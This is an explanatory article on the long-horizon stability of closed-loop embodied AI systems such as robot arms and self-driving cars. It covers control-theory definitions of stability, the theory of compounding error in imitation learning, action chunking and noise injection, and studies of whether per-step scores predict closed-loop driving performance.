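# Evaluating the long-horizon stability of closed-loop embodied AI systems

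## What is a closed loop, and when is it stable?

An embodied AI system is a machine with a body, sensors and a trained model that chooses its movements, such as a warehouse picking arm, a walking robot or a self-driving car. Each movement changes what the sensors pick up next, and engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, organises its whole account around this loop. Long-horizon stability concerns what happens to small errors when the loop runs for hundreds or thousands of steps. A gripper that lands a few millimetres off may correct itself, stay that far off, or drift until it misses the object.

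The mathematics comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems that change over time. Machine learning uses the word "stability" differently. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can mean a model still performs well when its data shift. The control-theory sense is the relevant one for a robot in motion.

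### Once round the loop

Moving items from one bin to another is a convenient example, partly because robots already do it commercially. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) class warehouse picking as a production technology, and the roboticists they interviewed put its reliability above 99%. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) describes a research version, in which a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper, an over-the-shoulder camera and a wrist camera moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins.

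Say the next item is a battery. The cameras send images to the policy, the rule (usually a trained network) that turns observations into actions. Some robots use a perception module to estimate where the battery lies and a separate planner to find a path to it. A vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, does both jobs in one network. It typically predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before the policy replans. A low-level controller converts these actions into motor commands that move the arm and close the fingers. Suppose the fingers catch only the end of the battery, and it rolls two centimetres towards the corner. The next images show the battery in a new place, partly hidden by the gripper, and the policy has to choose its next actions from them.

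In symbols:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(observation of x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, which includes the joint angles and speeds, the position of every item, and anything else physical that affects what happens next. The action is u(t), the policy is π, and f is the dynamics, or how the robot and its surroundings change in response to an action. An observation contains less information than the state. For example, a picture of a battery shows its shape but leaves its weight and friction uncertain. Theoretical work often avoids this difficulty by assuming that the policy receives x(t) directly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption.

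Substituting the second equation into the first gives a rule in which x(t+1) depends only on x(t). The policy is now part of the dynamics, so stability is a property of the policy together with a particular robot and its surroundings, and nobody can determine it from the network alone.

For example, let e(t) be the sideways gap between gripper and battery, and suppose the policy commands a move of −k·e(t), which the arm carries out exactly. Then e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t), so with the same arm, the outcome depends on k. With k = 0.5, the gap halves at every step, and 10 mm shrinks to about a hundredth of a millimetre in ten steps. With k = 0, the gap stays at 10 mm. With k = 2.5, the arm overshoots and the gap grows at every step, from 10 mm to 15 mm on the other side, then to 22.5 mm, and to more than half a metre after ten steps. In a linear system with many variables, a matrix replaces 1 −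 k, and errors shrink to zero from every starting point exactly when all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than one in absolute value.

### Two kinds of evaluation

A per-step score compares a policy's output with recorded data, and the output has no effect on what the policy sees next. For the bin task, the data would be demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. The tester shows the policy each recorded frame in turn and compares its action with the person's. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, scored four policies this way for a low-cost arm that picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. The score was the absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated commands, averaged over the frames, the six joints and the steps the robot would execute before replanning.

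Suppose the policy's action would have knocked the battery into the corner. In the recording, the battery is still where the demonstrator left it, so the mistake adds a little to the average error and has no further consequences. In a closed-loop evaluation, the policy moves the arm, on hardware or in a simulator, and then has to continue with the battery in the corner. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that testing on recorded data assumes the robot never leaves the range of states in the data.

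Driving researchers use the same two tests, whose results can differ for some additional reasons. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, per-step metrics often penalise a manoeuvre that differs from the human driver's but is just as valid, and the other cars in a recording do not react. Closed-loop results also have weaknesses, since they depend on the simulator's physics, details of the controller and chance events. In replay tests on *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, the recorded route fixes how far the car gets, so the score cannot show whether a planner gains safety by giving up progress. That trade-off appeared only when the planners drove in the CARLA simulator.

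Some failures never appear in the recorded demonstrations. The most common of these in Cowling's study was an arm that never left its rest pose, which could not appear in the demonstrations because the person always moved.

The phrase "open-loop" causes confusion because papers use it in two senses. Open-loop evaluation is another name for a per-step score. In open-loop execution, a moving robot carries out planned actions without taking new observations. Zhang and colleagues explain that the policy receives an observation before it predicts a chunk of actions, but not while the robot executes the chunk. In Cowling's study, the number of steps executed between observations ranged from 24 for one policy to 100 for another. At the recording rate of 30 frames per second, 100 steps last more than three seconds. A robot can therefore undergo a closed-loop evaluation while spending most of its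 time in open-loop execution.

### What stability means

The weakest notion of stability is boundedness, which means that the distance between the state and the intended state never exceeds some fixed limit. The definition usually comes with conditions. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the distance stays bounded if the system starts close to its equilibrium and the input acting on it is small. A gripper that trembles within 5 mm of the battery forever is bounded, though it may never pick the battery up.

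A system is asymptotically stable if runs that start near the target stay near it and their distance from it shrinks to zero. The stability is exponential if the distance after t steps is at most a·bᵗ times the starting distance, for some positive a and some b between 0 and 1. A smaller b means a faster return. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to the target. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) defines these terms for a target set instead of a single point, which suits the bin task better because "battery in the second bin, gripper empty" describes many states. To prove that a system returns to its target, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every run in the region of attraction.

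For most of a run, though, the arm is nowhere near its final state and should not be. The useful property is that a nudged run rejoins the path it would otherwise have followed, and return to a point does not guarantee this. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) points to systems that settle at the origin even though small changes to the start or the input can send their trajectories apart on the way. Incremental stability therefore compares two runs with each other. In the exponential form that Zhang and colleagues use, "exponential incremental input-to-state stability", there are constants C and ρ such that, for any two runs and every step t,

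‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ⁻¹·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C·Σ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k = 1, …, t−1. The unprimed and primed symbols belong to the two runs, and the double bars measure the size of a difference. On the left is the gap between the runs at step t. The first term on the right is what remains of the gap they started with. The second adds up what remains of every later difference in their inputs, with old differences counting for less than recent ones. For a robot under a policy, u and u′ are disturbances on top of the policy's own actions: a slipping joint, a bump, a slightly wrong command.

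The decay factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of a disturbance remains after each step. The constant C is at least 1 and allows a gap to widen before it shrinks. If C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, a starting gap of 10 mm may grow at first, but the bound limits it to 20 mm throughout and to about 2 mm by step 22. If the inputs also differ by 1 mm at every step, their combined effect never exceeds C/(1 − ρ) = 20 mm, however long the run lasts. At ρ = 0.99 that limit rises to 200 mm, which is too loose to be much use for picking up batteries.

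The definition is demanding because it covers every pair of starting states, and contact easily violates it. If the gripper positions in two runs differ by one millimetre, one gripper may close on the battery while the other pushes it under a towel, and nothing then makes the runs converge. Zhang and colleagues allow for local versions of the property, and a local version is probably the most one can hope for in a manipulation task.

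A system is open-loop stable, in the execution sense of the phrase, if it satisfies the inequality without any feedback from the policy. A common example is an arm whose low-level controller pulls it towards each commanded position, at least while it moves through free space. A learned policy can still destabilise such a system through its own feedback. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that some systems are stable both on their own and under the expert's control, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer exponentially compounding error on them, meaning that earlier mistakes lead to states where later mistakes are larger.

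### Stability, safety and success

Safety differs from stability. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) follows an old distinction from computer science, in which safety means that bad things do not happen and liveness means that good things eventually happen. A system is safe with respect to a set of states if every run that starts in the set stays in it, which is called forward invariance. For the bin task, the set might contain all states in which the arm keeps a certain distance from the nearest person. Asymptotic stability is a liveness property because it requires the system to eventually converge to a set. It overlaps with safety, because a run that starts inside an asymptotically stable set also stays there. But if a run starts outside the set, the arm may hit someone before the system returns to it.

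Success is a separate concept, meaning that the robot reaches the stated goal within the allowed time and under stated rules about retries and help. The rules matter because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a 90% success rate with retries is not the same result as 90% at the first attempt.

A robot can be stable and still fail at its task, as Cowling's motionless arm did. One policy had learned from demonstrations that still included the idle moments before the person began to move. In 96% of its rollouts, or runs on the real robot, the arm never left its rest pose, and it completed the task in 3 of 110. An arm at rest is about as stable as a robot can be, since its motion is bounded, it hits nobody, and two such runs never diverge.

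A car can be stable around the wrong path. Suppose its lane-keeping works perfectly, so that it returns to the centre of the lane after a gust of wind, but its perception has missed the cones that close that lane ahead. Two runs that converge on the closed lane still satisfy the inequality above, because it has no term for where the car should be going.

An unstable system can still succeed at its task. After a slight push, a walking robot may place its feet differently for the rest of the walk, never returning to the motion it would have followed without the push, and still reach the far wall. *Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) treats walking as metastable, meaning that it persists for a long time but eventually breaks down under random disturbances, such as those from rough ground. If the chance of a fall is 1 in 10,000 at every step,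 the robot has a 99.8% chance of crossing a room of 20 steps without falling, but only about a 14% chance of completing 20,000 steps. For such a gait, it is more useful to ask how far the robot has to walk than whether the gait is "stable".

### Catastrophic failure

A catastrophic failure is one from which the system cannot recover, even if it does little damage. A collision that breaks the arm is catastrophic, and so is a battery rolling off the table, because the arm cannot reach the floor. A person could pick the battery up in two seconds, but that would be an intervention, which is any outside help a run needs to continue.

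Arkhangelskiy's benchmark makes this distinction in its scoring. It counts items lost outside the workspace, items dropped and still uncollected at the end of the episode, and safety stops as hard failures, and records their completion time as infinite. A run that hits the time limit while the robot is still working counts as slow, with its true completion time unknown. The distinction is imperfect, because the robot might have retrieved an item left on the table if the episode had lasted another minute. It is still useful, because otherwise a robot retrying a missed grasp and one that has dropped a battery on the floor would both count as unfinished, even though only the first would benefit from more time.

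### Which runs count as long

Gao and colleagues observe that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes. Reliability on one timescale does not guarantee reliability on another. A single task can be long, such as finding a cup, washing it and putting it in a particular place, and each stage depends on the ones before it. If a task has twenty stages and the robot completes each stage it reaches 99% of the time, it finishes the whole task only 82% of the time. The robot also has to remember what it has already done. Gao and colleagues cite a set of 26 simulated tasks, averaging more than 1,000 steps each, in which about two thirds of the subtasks require memory. The better of the two policies they compare succeeded 21.5% of the time.

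A robot may also do many short tasks in a row without a reset, so that each starts in the state the last one left. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a one-hour test of this kind, in which a humanoid moves items from two bins into an open box passing on a conveyor. The testers refilled the bins if the stock fell below 10% and the robot had failed three times in a row. This rule is sensible, but refilling the bins is an intervention, so the test is not equivalent to an hour of unassisted operation.

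Over days of operation, batteries, network faults and changes in the surroundings begin to affect the system. Gao and colleagues list 104 combined days of autonomous service across four deployments of one mobile-robot project, and 13 hours of continuous espresso-making by a robot arm policy. They add that duration alone doesn't establish uptime or the amount of human help. Rivière and Denain mention that robots could make up for slow movement by working 20 hours a day. At an illustrative 300 picks an hour, a robot would attempt 6,000 picks in such a day, and at 99% reliability 60 of them would fail. If the arm can try again by itself, the retries take a few minutes, but if each failure needs a person, someone has to walk over to the robot three times an hour.

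## Why do small errors grow over a long run?

Consider a machine whose state is a single number x, its distance from where it should be. Without any control the distance grows by 20% at every step, and a policy counteracts this by issuing a command u:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t)

The policy learns from an expert, which can be a person or an existing controller. Here the expert uses u = −0.3x, so the distance shrinks by 10% a step. Suppose two policies copy it imperfectly. Imitator A reacts too weakly, with u = −0.19x. Imitator B reacts with the right strength but adds a constant offset, with u = −0.3x + 0.05.

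A per-step score compares each imitator's command with the expert's at every state the expert visits in a 100-step run from x = 1. A's error is 0.11x, which shrinks as x shrinks, while B's error is always 0.05. A therefore scores better, but B does better once the imitators control the machine themselves.

| | Imitator A | Imitator B |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the expert's run | 0.025 | 0.05 |
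| Next state under the imitator's own control | 1.01x | 0.9x + 0.05 |
| State at step 100 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| State at step 200 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

If the machine breaks at a distance of 5, A breaks it at step 162. A 100-step closed-loop test would end with A at 2.7 and the machine still working. B settles at 0.5 and stays there. Longer demonstrations would make the per-step score even more misleading. Over 1,000 expert steps, A's error falls to about 0.008 because the expert spends nearly all of that time close to zero, where the strength of the reaction hardly matters.

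Machine A fails because its errors grow as it drifts, and larger errors cause more drift. Most of the theory of compounding error is about how bad this can get and what changes to the policy or the training data would prevent it.

### The quadratic bound

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, gives a small example of how errors grow, in which a policy learns to steer a car in a video game from screenshots of a person playing. The policy was trained by behaviour cloning, which means fitting a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It failed three or four times per lap, and more data of the same kind did not fix this. Overfitting was not the cause, because the policy predicted the person's steering on unseen frames almost as well as on its training frames. The policy failed because a steering error takes the car away from the middle of the road. The screenshots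 then look unlike most of the training data, which makes another error more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this observation into a bound. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is off the road. Let ε be the imitator's error rate on the expert's runs, meaning the share of states in which it picks a different action from the expert. Until the imitator first picks a different action, its run is identical to one the expert would have produced. The chance that the first departure happens at step t is therefore at most the error rate at step t, and these chances add up to at most Tε. After the departure the training data offer no guarantee, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which is at most T in total. Multiplying the two gives

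J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected cost of a whole run. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, independent mistakes would add up to 0.1 per run, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. At T = 1,000 it allows a failure at every step, so it no longer rules anything out.

Some tasks do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous prediction as input. If the error rate is 0.001 when the previous item is correct, his formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 items.

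One of the two factors of T comes from assuming that a mistake spoils the rest of the run, but an expert who took over immediately afterwards could often recover within a few steps. If a single wrong action adds at most r to the cost when the expert acts from then on, Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most rTε, which grows only linearly with T. In this bound, ε must be the error rate on the imitator's own runs, and recorded demonstrations do not include those runs.

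Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data. The imitator acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the next policy trains on all the data gathered so far. In the racing game, Bagnell reports that DAgger quickly got close to zero failures per lap with the same number of labelled examples. DAgger would also reveal imitator A's errors, because A's root-mean-square error on its own first 100 steps is about 0.2, four times B's. The drawback is that an expert must be available during training and must say how to steer while the imitator is driving.

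### Removing the horizon with log-loss

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the quadratic penalty associated with learning from recordings alone came from the choice of loss and from the analysis. The usual view had long been that only interaction could remove this penalty. The paper considers policies that assign a probability to each possible action. The log-loss, which is also used to train language models, is the sum of log(1/p) over every step of every demonstration, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action.

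Their proof counts runs instead of steps. Let q be the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at least once during a run, and let R be the largest total reward a run can earn. The imitator then loses at most R·q, however many steps the run has. It makes no difference whether q refers to the expert's runs or the imitator's, because the two are identical up to the first departure. The older argument in effect bounds q by Tε. Minimising the log-loss over whole demonstrations makes q itself small, at a rate that does not involve T. With probability at least 1 − δ, an imitator trained on n demonstrations from a deterministic expert falls short of that expert's expected reward by at most

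8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of policies the training could have chosen from. For a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

This result depends on several conditions. If the robot can earn a reward of up to 1 at every step, R equals T and the loss grows linearly again. The same network must choose the action at every step, because using a separate policy for each step brings back another factor of T. If the expert acts randomly, it is harder to copy, and the guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

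The candidate policies must also include the expert's own, an assumption Bagnell considers generally far too strict. A robot may lack the cameras or joints that a human demonstrator relies on. According to *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), such a learner cannot avoid some mistakes, and it needs to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious.

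Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game BeamRider. They rescaled the total reward so that its maximum did not increase with run length. The walker's shortfall did not depend on run length, and the BeamRider agent's shortfall shrank slightly as runs got longer.

### What changes with continuous actions

In a game with a few buttons, an imitator can match the expert exactly for a whole run. But a robot arm takes commands such as joint angles, and an imitator that commands 20.01 degrees where the expert commanded 20 has departed from the expert. The chance of a departure is then 1 from the first step, so a bound of R·q is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner given n exact samples of a function with limited slope can get within about 1/n of the function on average, yet still have an expected error rate of 100%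 if only an exact match counts as right. Rounding the commands to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can compound.

So with continuous actions there is always a small error, and, as mentioned earlier, it can compound exponentially even if the machine is stable both on its own and under the expert. The argument of Simchowitz and colleagues uses two machines that a learner cannot tell apart. In both, the state has two parts, y and z. The demonstrations that could reveal the difference keep y at zero, and along z the two machines and their experts behave identically. The learner copies what it can see along z, but it also needs some reaction a·y to a sideways deviation that no demonstration contains. With the settings used in the simulation described below, the deviation evolves as follows:

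machine 1: y(t+1) = (1.125 + a)·y(t)

machine 2: y(t+1) = (−0.969 + a)·y(t)

The deviation shrinks on both machines only if both brackets lie between −1 and 1. That interval is 2 wide, and the brackets differ by about 2.09 whatever the value of a, so at least one machine is unstable. With the best compromise, a ≈ −0.08, the deviation grows by 4.7% a step on both.

Each expert avoids the problem because its reaction suits its own machine. Expert 1 uses a = −1.125 and expert 2 uses a = 0.969, and each cancels a deviation in one step. Applying expert 1's reaction to machine 2 would more than double the deviation.

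Left alone, Machine 1 settles even though 1.125 exceeds 1, because a coupling between y and z pulls the deviation back. The expert's visible behaviour along z happens to cancel that coupling. A learner that copies this behaviour also cancels the coupling, but doesn't learn what the expert does to keep the machine stable without it. Sending no commands would keep both machines stable, but it would ignore the demonstrations.

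In the full construction, the first deviation comes from estimation error. Half of the runs start in a separate region where the expert follows a complicated function. The learner can only estimate this function, and the estimation error pushes the state slightly sideways. The multiplication then makes this deviation grow.

The resulting theorem covers imitators that the paper calls simple. Their average action varies smoothly with the state, they are Markovian (the action depends only on the current state), and any random noise has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary network trained with squared error is one example. On the worst problem in the family, the execution error of such an imitator is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ·ε, where H is the horizon and ε now measures the achievable action error on the expert's states. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and about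 17,000 after 200. The bound grows only up to a ceiling, which is lower for policies that are allowed to be steeper or more curved.

The bound applies to any training method in which the learner never interacts with the machine, including behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards. It also requires that the learner train without being given the machine's dynamics, because a learner given the dynamics could consider only policies that are stable on that machine.

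A policy that is not simple can also avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable machine that has an unknown sign. A policy with memory can work out the sign by comparing its last command with the result, then cancel the deviation. A policy can instead choose at random between the two candidate reactions at every step. Each choice has a 50% chance of removing the deviation and otherwise more than doubles it. After ten steps, fewer than one run in a thousand still has any deviation, but in that run it has grown more than a thousandfold. An average over a modest number of rollouts would make this policy look excellent.

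If the machine itself is unstable, as in the example of A and B, no choice of policy is enough in general to keep small errors from growing. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that grows like 2ᴴ until the error reaches a constant size. The bound holds for any policy that comes from the expert's recordings alone, including policies with memory and arbitrary randomness. The proof requires at least 43 state variables for a horizon of 100 steps, and they note that clever strategies can still prevent this growth in some one-variable systems.

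They also simulated a four-dimensional version of the stable construction, with 8,192 demonstrations and rollouts of up to 32 steps. There is one direction in which the expert never moves, so any movement in that direction measures the imitator's error. With behaviour cloning trained on a squared-error loss, errors compounded strongly. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages, did better, and it improved further when it executed actions in chunks of four or eight.

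Two untrained controls, random commands and zero commands, produced larger errors at first, but these stopped accumulating and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy. Neither control would be useful for the expert's task, but the comparison shows that the learned feedback destabilized a machine that would have settled by itself. In one training run, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while its rollouts got worse. The system was built to be difficult, so these results show that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

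### Executing actions in chunks

If harmful feedback is the problem, acting on observations less often may help. Roboticists were already using action chunks, which are sequences of actions executed without new observations, to tolerate slow networks and cope with pauses in human demonstrations. Control engineers tend to distrust chunking because the robot cannot correct errors partway through a chunk. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunks can prevent errors from compounding exponentially on a machine that is stable under open-loop execution.

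While a chunk of actions runs, the policy cannot react to its own mistakes and make them worse, and the machine's stability shrinks any deviation. If the chunk is long enough, the deviation becomes so small that the policy's next decision cannot restore it to its former size, even if the policy overreacts. The total squared deviation from the expert's run is then at most a constant times the squared action error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

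The chunks can be fairly short. The required length is the logarithm of a constant divided by log(1/ρ), where ρ is the decay factor from the definition of incremental stability. The constant depends on how steeply the policy reacts and on how far gaps can widen before they shrink. If disturbances faded by 10% a step, a constant of 10 would require 22 steps, and a constant of 100 would require 44. In theory, making chunks longer than required brings little further benefit.

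The robot has to execute the chunk, because a policy that predicts 20 actions, executes one and then predicts again is still reacting at every step. The theorem also assumes that each chunk is what a policy would do on some internal model of the machine, and that the policy is stable on that model, though the model need not be accurate. Chunking networks in practice do not enforce this condition, and neither did Zhang and colleagues in their experiments.

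One of those experiments used the construction of Simchowitz and colleagues, with policies that executed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions at a time. All of them reached a training error of at most one in a million, so a per-step score could hardly have distinguished them. In closed loop, the policy that replanned at every step suffered compounding error, and executing more actions before replanning reduced it.

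Another experiment used a simulated arm that has to hang up a tool. The demonstrations came from a deterministic policy that saw the full state, so hidden information and varied human strategies could not explain any benefit. Success improved drastically when the arm executed slightly longer chunks, but fell again when they became too long. At 20 commands per second, a chunk of 32 commands leaves the arm without new observations for 1.6 seconds. Training networks to predict further ahead also helped, but much less than executing more of each prediction.

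This arm took position commands, which a fast low-level controller tracked, and Zhang and colleagues credit that controller with making the arm stable. They found that chunking had the opposite effect on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, and was disastrous there. The example of A and B shows why, since its machine multiplies any uncorrected deviation by 1.2 at every step. A ten-step chunk therefore turns 1 mm into about 6 mm before the policy can respond.

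### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Given the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, the obvious thing to change for unstable machines is the data. They prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential compounding if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the surrounding states. Zhang and colleagues offer a practical way to get useful spread. In half of the demonstrations, they add random noise to each command as the machine executes it, but record the command the expert intended. The data then contain small deviations and the expert's responses to them.

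Suppose the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The expert's run no longer settles at zero, and imitator A's root-mean-square error over 100 noisy steps rises from 0.025 to about 0.075. Imitator B's error is still 0.05, so the per-step score now correctly ranks B ahead of A.

For a smooth machine that is incrementally stable under the expert, the guarantee is that total squared deviation is at most a constant times

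T·(squared action error on the mixed data)/σ²

where σ is the size of the noise. The deviation grows at most linearly with the horizon T, even if the machine is unstable on its own. Larger noise improves the bound, up to a limit set by how sharply the dynamics and the policy curve.

Noise works well here because both the noise and the imitator's mistakes are errors in the command, so the machine amplifies them in the same directions. The demonstrations therefore contain the most corrections where mistakes would grow fastest, and few where they would die out anyway. The noise does not have to reach every possible state, and nobody has to run the imitator first to find out where it fails.

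If every demonstration were noisy, the expert might almost never pass through the exact states of an undisturbed run. When a machine has many inputs, random disturbances nearly always have about the same overall size, so the noisy states form a shell around the undisturbed path, with very little data in the middle. Zhang and colleagues construct a policy that matches the expert on all the noisy data but is still wrong near the undisturbed path. The undisturbed half of the demonstrations provides the missing data there.

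Recording the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones is a worse mistake, because the policy then learns to reproduce the noise. On HalfCheetah, with disturbances of about 0.4 per motor on a scale from −1 to 1, this mistake was catastrophic. The same noise improved performance when the intended commands were recorded.

In 300-step runs on HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that repeatedly adjusts the noise to the learned policy's errors. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. The humanoid can fall over, so its expert could tolerate less disturbance, and the researchers capped the noise at a level where the demonstrations still lasted 80% of their full length. The exact share of noisy runs made little difference once there were enough of them.

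Noise also helped on the tool-hanging task, which is already stable, but it does not combine perfectly with chunks. A network that predicts a long chunk does not receive the states in between, so it cannot infer which disturbance the expert was responding to, and the expert's corrections start to look like random variation.

### Applying the theorems to a particular robot

These results do not give the growth rate for any particular robot. A lower bound shows that a bad case exists, and the figure of 5% a step comes from a system designed for the proof. The walker that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, but its performance did not deteriorate as the horizon grew. That result is consistent with the theorem, which describes the worst system in a family. It does mean that "imitation errors grow exponentially" is too strong as a general statement about robots.

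The positive results have a similar gap. To calculate a safe chunk length, an engineer would need the decay factor, the widening constant and the steepness of the policy, but all three are usually unknown for a real arm with a large network. The engineer would also have to measure whether a particular arm is stable under open-loop execution. Contact easily breaks incremental stability, and it also breaks the smoothness that the noise theorem assumes. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to piecewise-smooth dynamics but have not proved it. They also caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work.

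The theorems on continuous control also leave out failures caused by missing information, since they assume a fully observed state. Bagnell describes a drone that learned with DAgger to fly through a forest and came close to a human pilot's performance. Many of its remaining crashes were caused by missing information rather than compounding error. The drone dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. Even with more corrective data, the policy would not have known where the first tree was, and Bagnell suggested adding memory.

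Zhang and colleagues measure distance from the expert's run, which does not always track success. They also cap the error at each step at a fixed value so rare unbounded runs do not dominate the average. As a result, a humanoid that has wandered off its path and one that has fallen receive the same error if both exceed the cap.

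## Do per-step scores predict closed-loop performance?

Imitator A, in the example above, had the better per-step score but still broke the machine. To find out how often such reversals happen, researchers rank a group of trained systems by per-step score and by closed-loop performance, then compare the rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If the per-step score measures error, a useful score has a negative ρ, because lower error should go with better closed-loop performance.

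Distance from a human driver's path poorly predicts closed-loop performance across driving systems of different designs. A newer score based on traffic rules predicted it very well in one comparison and badly in another. Within a single family of models, per-step error and closed-loop failures usually fall together as researchers add data or computing power.

### Distance from the human driver's path

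The traditional per-step score in driving is displacement error, the average distance between the positions a system plans for the next few seconds and the positions the human driver reached. Researchers have long had doubts about it. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment by Codevilla and colleagues with 45 driving models, in which good per-step scores did not necessarily mean good driving, although some per-step metrics predicted driving quality better than others.

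Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that planners with higher open-loop scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores. They used nuPlan, a simulator and dataset with 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives planners the exact map and the exact positions of other road users, so perception errors don't affect the scores. The open-loop score rewards closeness to the human's path over eight seconds, while the closed-loop score rewards safe, comfortable progress over 15 seconds of simulated driving. Both run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), so a useful open-loop score would give a positive ρ. For the six planners in their main comparison that were not hybrids of two others, ρ is −0.77.

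The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 that follows a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, scored 77 in closed loop and 38 in open loop. A small network called PDM-Open scored 54 in closed loop and 86 in open loop. In one scenario, the formula took a different lane from the human driver, which sharply lowered its open-loop score but caused no problems in closed loop. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop its errors accumulated and it drifted off the road.

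The simulator may favour the formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, notes that the simulated traffic uses a similar driver model. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the formula scored almost the same (76) when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, and it still beat every purely learned planner.

Dauner and colleagues also changed the open-loop score without changing the driving. Their planner PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best, scored 92 in closed loop and 42 in open loop. They then added a network that adjusted only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead. The open-loop score doubled to 84, but the closed-loop score stayed at 92 because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan. When they let the network adjust the whole plan, the open-loop score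 rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

A planner can even get a good displacement error without camera input. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network on the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, its average error was 0.35 m. Two well-known camera-based systems, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 m and 0.46 m in versions that also received the car's motion. This is partly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths barely got worse.

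The experiment shows that the score cannot distinguish a system that uses its cameras from one that has none. It used only recordings, so it does not show how any of these systems would drive. The score can be more informative when the driving is more varied. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a similar camera-free network had the highest displacement error of five models and also drove worst in closed loop, while UniAD and VAD did well on both measures. The paper still calls closed-loop evaluation essential.

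Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using published results for seven planners. Their closed-loop measure is the Driving Score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For each route, the score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A separate success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

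Of the seven planners, UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73, but the second-lowest Driving Score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had the highest Driving Score, 65.89, with an error of 0.92. Wang and colleagues report a correlation (ρ) of −0.36, but the seven pairs of numbers in their table give −0.14. The negative sign depends on TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest score. Without TCP, ρ is +0.37, meaning that planners with larger errors tended to have higher Driving Scores. With so few planners, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

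UniAD also has the lowest error and the lowest Driving Score among five systems in *MAPLE* (2026). Its low Driving Score may be partly due to having less information about where to go, since it received only navigation commands while the other four received target points along the route.

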